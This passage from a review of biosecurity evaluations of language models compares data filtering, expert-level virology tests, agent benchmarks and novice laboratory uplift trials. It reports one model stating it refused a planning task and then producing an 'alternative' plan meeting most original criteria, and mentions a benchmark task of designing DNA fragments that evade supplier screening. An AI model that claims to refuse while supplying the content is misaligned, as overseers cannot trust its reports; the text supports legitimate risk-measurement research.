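OpenAI's tests are better for estimating what an attacker could do with gpt-oss because they include written answers, practical troubleshooting, web access and a serious attempt to undo the safety training. Maiwald and colleagues have much better evidence of what a filter does, but they don't try to translate changes in loss or correlation into biological risk, and no benchmark yet exists for doing so. Filtering was also easier for them because databases label each protein by organism, while a paragraph about a virus has no label marking it as dangerous.

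Cost explains part of the difference between the designs. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, or $8.4 million at $4 per hour. The smaller gpt-oss-20b took slightly more than a tenth as much compute, so training an otherwise identical model on unfiltered data would have cost about $900,000, plus the later training that teaches it to follow instructions. That is a lot of money for an academic group but not for a large AI company. OpenAI could have published the unfiltered model's scores without releasing the model. Comparing the two models on the tests OpenAI was already running would have measured the filter's effect.

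### Which tests should decide whether a filter is precise

A precise filter removes dangerous knowledge and leaves related useful knowledge intact. For language models, most evidence of precision comes from the textbook-style questions in WMDP and MMLU. The argument for relying on these tests is that they take little compute, work on models small enough to train both with and without filtering, and can show that a filtered model still knows biology at a student's level, which is all that most chatbot users need.

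The objection is that WMDP and MMLU miss the hard cases, which fall between hazardous and general knowledge. A filter could remove nearly everything a working virologist knows about growing and handling viruses and still look precise, because WMDP scores would fall while MMLU, which has few questions about laboratory practice, would barely change. Expert-written tasks that require a model to plan or fix real experiments would reveal that loss. They would also show whether a filter that lowers WMDP scores had left the model's practical abilities intact.

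Textbook questions are enough to reject a clumsy filter, but not to establish that a filter is precise at the level where specialists work. Claims that filtering is too imprecise to be useful should meet the same standard. They require expert tasks that compare the filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one. They also require a carefully developed filter, for example one where the removed documents are replaced with harmless biology so that the model doesn't train on less biology overall.

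A company that keeps its weights private can accept a less precise filter, because it could train a copy of the filtered model on the removed text for approved scientists. The protein results suggest that this extra training could take little compute. For an open-weight model, this is the main weakness of filtering, because an attacker who has the data can do the same training.

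## From test scores to laboratory work: expert-level tests and a trial with novices

Researchers have given the strongest commercial models expert-level tasks of the kind needed to test a filter's precision, and have measured whether such models help people in a real laboratory. None of these studies tested a filter, because none compared a filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one. But they show how much can go wrong between a correct answer and a finished experiment, so any test score is limited evidence of the harm a filter prevents.

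### Questions about failed experiments

Jasper Götting of SecureBio and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025. According to SecureBio, it has 322 questions on practical work with viruses, with a focus on why an experiment went wrong. Many include images. In the bread example, a similar question would show a photograph of a cut loaf with a list of statements about what the baker did wrong. The test covers methods with both peaceful and harmful uses, and leaves out general molecular biology and openly hazardous material.

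The focus is on troubleshooting because novices lack the experience it requires. A published protocol describes a procedure that worked, but someone trying it for the first time will often fail at some step. An experienced virologist may recognise the cause from the look of the cells. This is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and rarely write down. If lacking it is what stops novices, a test of tacit knowledge should be a better guide to harm than a test of textbook facts.

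The answer format also differs from WMDP's. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, describe it as a set of four to ten statements, from which the test-taker must mark every true one. With n statements, there are 2ⁿ ways to mark them and only one is right, so

chance level = (1/2)ⁿ

Someone who guessed true or false at random for each statement would get them all right 6.25% of the time with four statements, 3.1% with five and 0.1% with ten. If every length from four to ten were equally common, the average would be 1.8%. Someone who knew how many statements were true would do better. If exactly two of five were true, for example, there would be ten possible pairs, so a guess would succeed 10% of the time.

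Elimination helps less in this format. A test-taker who is certain about two of five statements has a 12.5% chance of guessing the other three correctly, compared with 50% for one who has ruled out two of four options in a single-answer question. Tricks such as choosing the longest option also don't help a test-taker decide how many statements to mark. But the correct statements are still given to the model, so it only has to recognize them.

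Expert virologists scored about 22%, although they had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could look things up, but not ask a language model or a colleague. This score makes their knowledge look worse than it is, because a question counts only if every statement in it is judged correctly. If someone judges each statement correctly with probability q, and the judgements are independent, the expected score on questions with n statements is qⁿ. With five statements per question, an expert who was right about 74% of the statements would score 22% and a model that was right about 88% would score 53%, so a gap of 14 percentage points on single statements becomes a gap of 31 points in the final score.

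In 2025, the leading reasoning model did better than 94% of the expert virologists, even in their own specialities. A year later, SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and became the second model, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to beat every expert on this test. *Section 2* of hugobowne's summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card reports a score of 57.4% for Mythos Preview. The GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scores are not strictly comparable, because SecureBio averages at least ten runs while Anthropic reports the best result among several versions of its model.

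Some developers use only part of the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* reports results only for the questions without images, on which experts scored 21.1%. It lists 279 questions in the full test instead of 322, so the developers may have used a different version. Readers comparing VCT scores should check that they cover the same questions.

In a filtering experiment, asking models to mark every true statement would lower the score they could get by guessing, but it would also bring low scores closer together. Suppose that a filter reduces a model's accuracy on single statements from 65% to 55%. On five-statement questions, which count as correct only if all five statements are judged correctly, the score falls from 11.6% to 5.0%. With 322 questions, that fall is about three times its standard error, while the ten-point fall in single-statement accuracy is nearly six times its own.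 Researchers who test small models this way should therefore report both the question score and the single-statement accuracy. Zhang and colleagues did something similar by counting how many marks would have to be added or removed to make each answer right.

### Tasks that require tools

Models usually score lower when questions have no answer options and the work is more realistic. *LABBench2*, the successor to the collection that includes ProtocolQA, has open-ended questions and tasks in which the model must find information or work with files. According to *LABBench2* (2026), leading models' accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the old collection, depending on the model. The questions are also new, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to the change of format.

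SecureBio has two sets of tasks for agents, which are models that work in steps, running software and reacting to the results. The three tasks in its Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (ABC-Bench) are to design DNA fragments that join into a target sequence, to design fragments that a DNA supplier's safety screening would miss, and to write code for a laboratory robot. ABLE has nine tasks along the path to a redesigned protein, including planning the whole project, finding the protein's structure in a database, choosing a design program and ranking the designs. SecureBio grades the tasks against reference answers, laboratory data or a rubric.

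GPT-5.5's results were less conclusive on these tasks than on the question tests. On ABC-Bench it did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.4, and better than the median expert, but did not set a record on any of the three tasks. Some of its failures, such as wrongly indented lines in a Python program, had nothing to do with biology.

On ABLE, the model refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions. On the planning task, it said in every run that it was refusing, but then often researched an "alternative" plan that met many of the criteria for the original one. On another task, it declined to recommend a design program but then named several correct ones.

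The score therefore depends heavily on how graders treat refusals. In a hypothetical example, a model attempts a task 20 times. It refuses in 12 attempts, though six of those responses still contain a correct answer, and it succeeds in six of the other eight. If graders count refusals as failures, the score is 6/20, or 30%. If they exclude refusals, it is 6/8, or 75%. If they grade whatever the model produced, it is 12/20, or 60%, which is the only one of the three figures that reflects how often a user would get a correct answer.

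Leaving out refusals can also distort a comparison between models. Claude Opus 4 did better than GPT-5.5 on SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test when only answered questions counted, but it refused to answer more than 90% of the questions. Those it answered may have been easier than the rest.

### A written protocol with eighteen ways to fail

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a longer test. Biologists with doctoral-level training but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders marked each protocol against a 96-point rubric that includes 18 critical points. A mistake on any of these would make the whole procedure fail.

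| Who wrote the protocol | Protocols | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone with tools | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists who used Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than six others who had only the internet. But nobody wrote one that would have worked, and the best still had two critical failures. Counting critical failures separately is useful because a protocol can score well and still fail. According to *Section 2*, the protocols that the model wrote alone earned 68% of the available points on average, yet each contained three to five mistakes that would have ruined the experiment.

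Even a small error rate at each step can make a long procedure likely to fail. If a protocol passes each critical point with probability p, independently of the others, it passes all 18 with probability p¹⁸. An average of 4.3 failures corresponds to p = 0.76, which gives a less than 1% chance of passing all 18. Anthropic had decided in advance to treat an average below 1.8 failures as notable. An average of 1.8 corresponds to p = 0.9, at which about 15% of protocols would pass every point.

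The trial's results are also noisy. Biologists with Opus 4.5 made fewer critical errors than those with the newer Opus 4.6, perhaps because they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, or perhaps by luck. With groups of ten, a difference of one failure is weak evidence about which model helps more. Anthropic adds that writing a perfect protocol would still be far from carrying it out, because the procedure is hard even for experts.

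### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured how well novices carried out laboratory work. The trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025, with 153 people who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main methods. About four fifths were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, which advised on the design but had no authority over it.

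An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. GPT-5 was added for the last two weeks. The models ran without the safety classifiers that would normally block dangerous requests. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before learning their group. They could then attend up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions.

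The five tasks together use harmless materials to imitate reverse genetics, which means making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants measured small volumes with a pipette, kept human cells growing through three rounds, and assembled two plasmids (small rings of DNA) from fragments. They also produced a harmless virus in cells and measured a quantity of RNA. The organisers told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

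The main outcome was whether participants completed the core sequence of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 participants with models completed it, compared with five of the 76 without. The table shows the success rates, some calculated from the differences and ratios in the paper. The risk ratio is the rate with models divided by the rate without.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
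|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| Core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, though cell culture comes closest (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at it, compared with 62.5% of those without, a significant difference (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four separate tasks, so this result could be due to chance. However, the group with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and typically in three attempts instead of four, which makes a real benefit more plausible.

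Participants with models also got further on the tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided the four later tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models than of the group without got that far. This is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. Their statistical analysis, which accounts for this, gives a probability of 81% to 96% that the models helped, depending on the task.

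After the trial, the researchers also pooled the five tasks to estimate the effect on a typical task, and found a 1.42-fold increase in success, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The same approach gives 1.32 for the core sequence, even though fewer people with models than without completed it. This estimate is higher than the raw result because it also uses data from pipetting, RNA measurement and the separate core tasks. Using that data is reasonable if the models help similarly across tasks, but the cloning result gives some reason to doubt that they do.

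### Why the models made so little difference

The obvious explanation is that text cannot teach manual skills. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant barriers for non-experts, and the trial offers some support. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, probably because videos show details of technique that written descriptions leave out.

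But the results for individual tasks fit this explanation badly. Hong and colleagues expected novices to find cell culture hard, because it depends heavily on clean technique and on judging the health of cells by eye. More than half succeeded without a model, and the models seemed to help most on this task. The models were least useful in cloning, where participants needed them to analyse DNA sequences and recommend the right fragments. The models often got these wrong. Participants who used them ordered materials sooner, but ordered the correct ones at about the same rate as everyone else. The models' errors were therefore at least part of the obstacle in cloning, and a later model might not make them.

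Poor use of the models may also have contributed. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some hardly used the models, and 40% never uploaded an image, the natural way to ask about a dish of cells. Novices may also fail to notice when an answer is wrong. Experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic reported that it helped most where the user knew least, but one warned that it might only seem that way because people miss errors outside their own field.

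In the trial, heavier use was not clearly associated with better results. The odds of success at cell culture were 1.39 times as high with heavier use, with a 95% interval of 0.71 to 2.73, so a substantial benefit remains possible. Even a clear association would have been hard to interpret, because people who are struggling may ask more questions.

The low completion rates matter more than either of these explanations, because they limit what the trial could detect. Hong and colleagues planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core sequence. A separate panel of specialists and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Only nine people across the two groups completed it. With so few completions, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%.

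To have an 80% chance of detecting that doubling with the same kind of test, a trial would need about 315 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part. Using easier tasks or running a longer trial might make the effect detectable at a lower cost.

The main result does not show that the models gave no help, because the interval for the core sequence includes the possibility that they cut completion by three quarters and the possibility that they raised it more than two and a half times. The result is much better evidence of how often novices succeed with models. Four of the 77 people with models completed the sequence, which gives a 95% range of about 2% to 13% for the true completion rate. At least seven in eight novices like these would therefore fail, even with eight weeks, a stocked laboratory and some of the best models of mid-2025.

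That conclusion does not extend to every attacker or to later models. The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project. But participants could work on the problem only during sessions, and they lacked the specialised tools that a determined group might add. Models have also improved a good deal since August 2025. Hong and colleagues advise against treating the result as a worst case.

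#### Ten volunteers at Los Alamos

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) had encountered the opposite difficulty in a small pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with the model and one without it succeeded. After a second attempt, the totals were four with the model and three without it.

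These numbers are far too small to settle anything. If the model made no difference, its users would still come out ahead by at least this much about a quarter of the time on the first attempt and half the time after the second. An expert also helped volunteers who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. The observations are more useful than the totals. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model did not make this error, but its long answers slowed people down.

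Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their pilot's task was too easy and recommended one that almost nobody in the control group could complete. Hong and colleagues' larger trial shows that a task can also be too hard for nearly everyone who has a model, in which case it detects only very strong help. Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommended dividing the work into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, which avoids this problem. In the larger trial, participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, so many never got the chance to show whether a model would have helped.

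### Large gains on a computer

Novices did much better with models when the work was done entirely on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 people biology problems with generous time limits of up to 13 hours. Ten, who had degrees in subjects such as English and film, answered questions, alternating between the internet alone and the internet plus models. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer computing tasks under one condition or the other. The models were from about the same generation as those in the laboratory trial.

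| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| DNA fragment design (ABC-Bench) | 16.7% | 77.8% | no score |
| Long-form virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | no score |

Across all the tests, the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose a little more than threefold, which is still a very large effect. The study's weakness is that ten people produced all the question-set results, and they knew when they had a model's help.

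Novices seem to have improved on the questions mostly by copying the models' answers. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, and the models often did better alone. On SecureBio's molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with models scored 25.3%. An uplift study built from exam questions therefore mostly measures the model's own score, minus the points users lose by doubting or misreading its answers. In a laboratory, copying an answer is not enough because the user must also carry it out.

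The exception in the last row, the long-form virology task, matters for filtering. The organisers gave everyone the published paper that describes the key method, and the models' advantage disappeared. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper let participants read the information they would otherwise have had to search for. The evidence is weak because the task had only 15 participants and a flaw in its instructions. But it agrees with the open-book test in *Deep Ignorance*, in which supplying the right abstract nearly closed the gap between filtered and unfiltered models.

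Models look less capable when judged by the written plans they help people produce than by their answers to exam questions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study in which 527 non-experts planned fictional attacks with or without an unreleased model. Experts graded each plan without knowing whether the model had been used. They found material uplift only for radiological weapons, although in biology they rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's in 19% of cases.

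"None" here means only that no improvement was material. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons and cover at least a tenth of the grading scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote a new plan with the model and when they used it to revise an old one. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are experts' predictions about what would happen.

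### What an uplift trial can reveal about a filter

A trial in which people do the laboratory work is the closest available measure of the harm a filter is meant to prevent. Its results reflect mistakes that no question set can capture, such as a contaminated flask or a user who believes a wrong answer. It also compares the model's help with what people could find on the internet.

The noise makes such a trial a very poor way to choose between filters. Suppose that 7% of novices complete a task with the internet alone, 14% with an unfiltered model, 10% with a filtered model and 8% with a model that has a better filter. The better filter removes 86% of the uplift and the other removes 57%. A trial would need about 2,500 people for each filtered model to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the significance level that Hong and colleagues used. Their trial took roughly 23,000 hours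 of participants' time, and one with 5,000 people attending as often would take about 740,000.

Counting completed steps instead of finished projects would reduce these numbers, but a more basic problem is that the tasks in such trials, which are harmless for safety reasons, consist largely of ordinary techniques such as growing cells and assembling DNA. As with the protocols in ProtocolQA, a precise filter would leave text about these techniques in the training data, so the filtered model and its unfiltered twin should help novices about equally. If the filtered model helped less, that would mainly show that filtering had damaged useful knowledge.

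Researchers could get around this by removing a harmless subject, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine. They could train two otherwise identical models, one with and one without text about an ordinary laboratory technique, and compare how well novices perform the technique with each. That would show whether filtering reduces the help novices get in practice, or whether they make up the difference by searching the web. Both models would have to be capable enough to help a novice. The models in *Deep Ignorance* probably are not, so both groups in a trial with them would probably do no better than people using the internet alone.

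Written answers and short troubleshooting tasks are more practical than a laboratory trial for choosing between filters, because a developer can run hundreds of them on both a filtered model and its unfiltered twin and repeat them cheaply. A laboratory trial makes more sense for testing whether the unfiltered model gives novices substantial help that a filter could remove.
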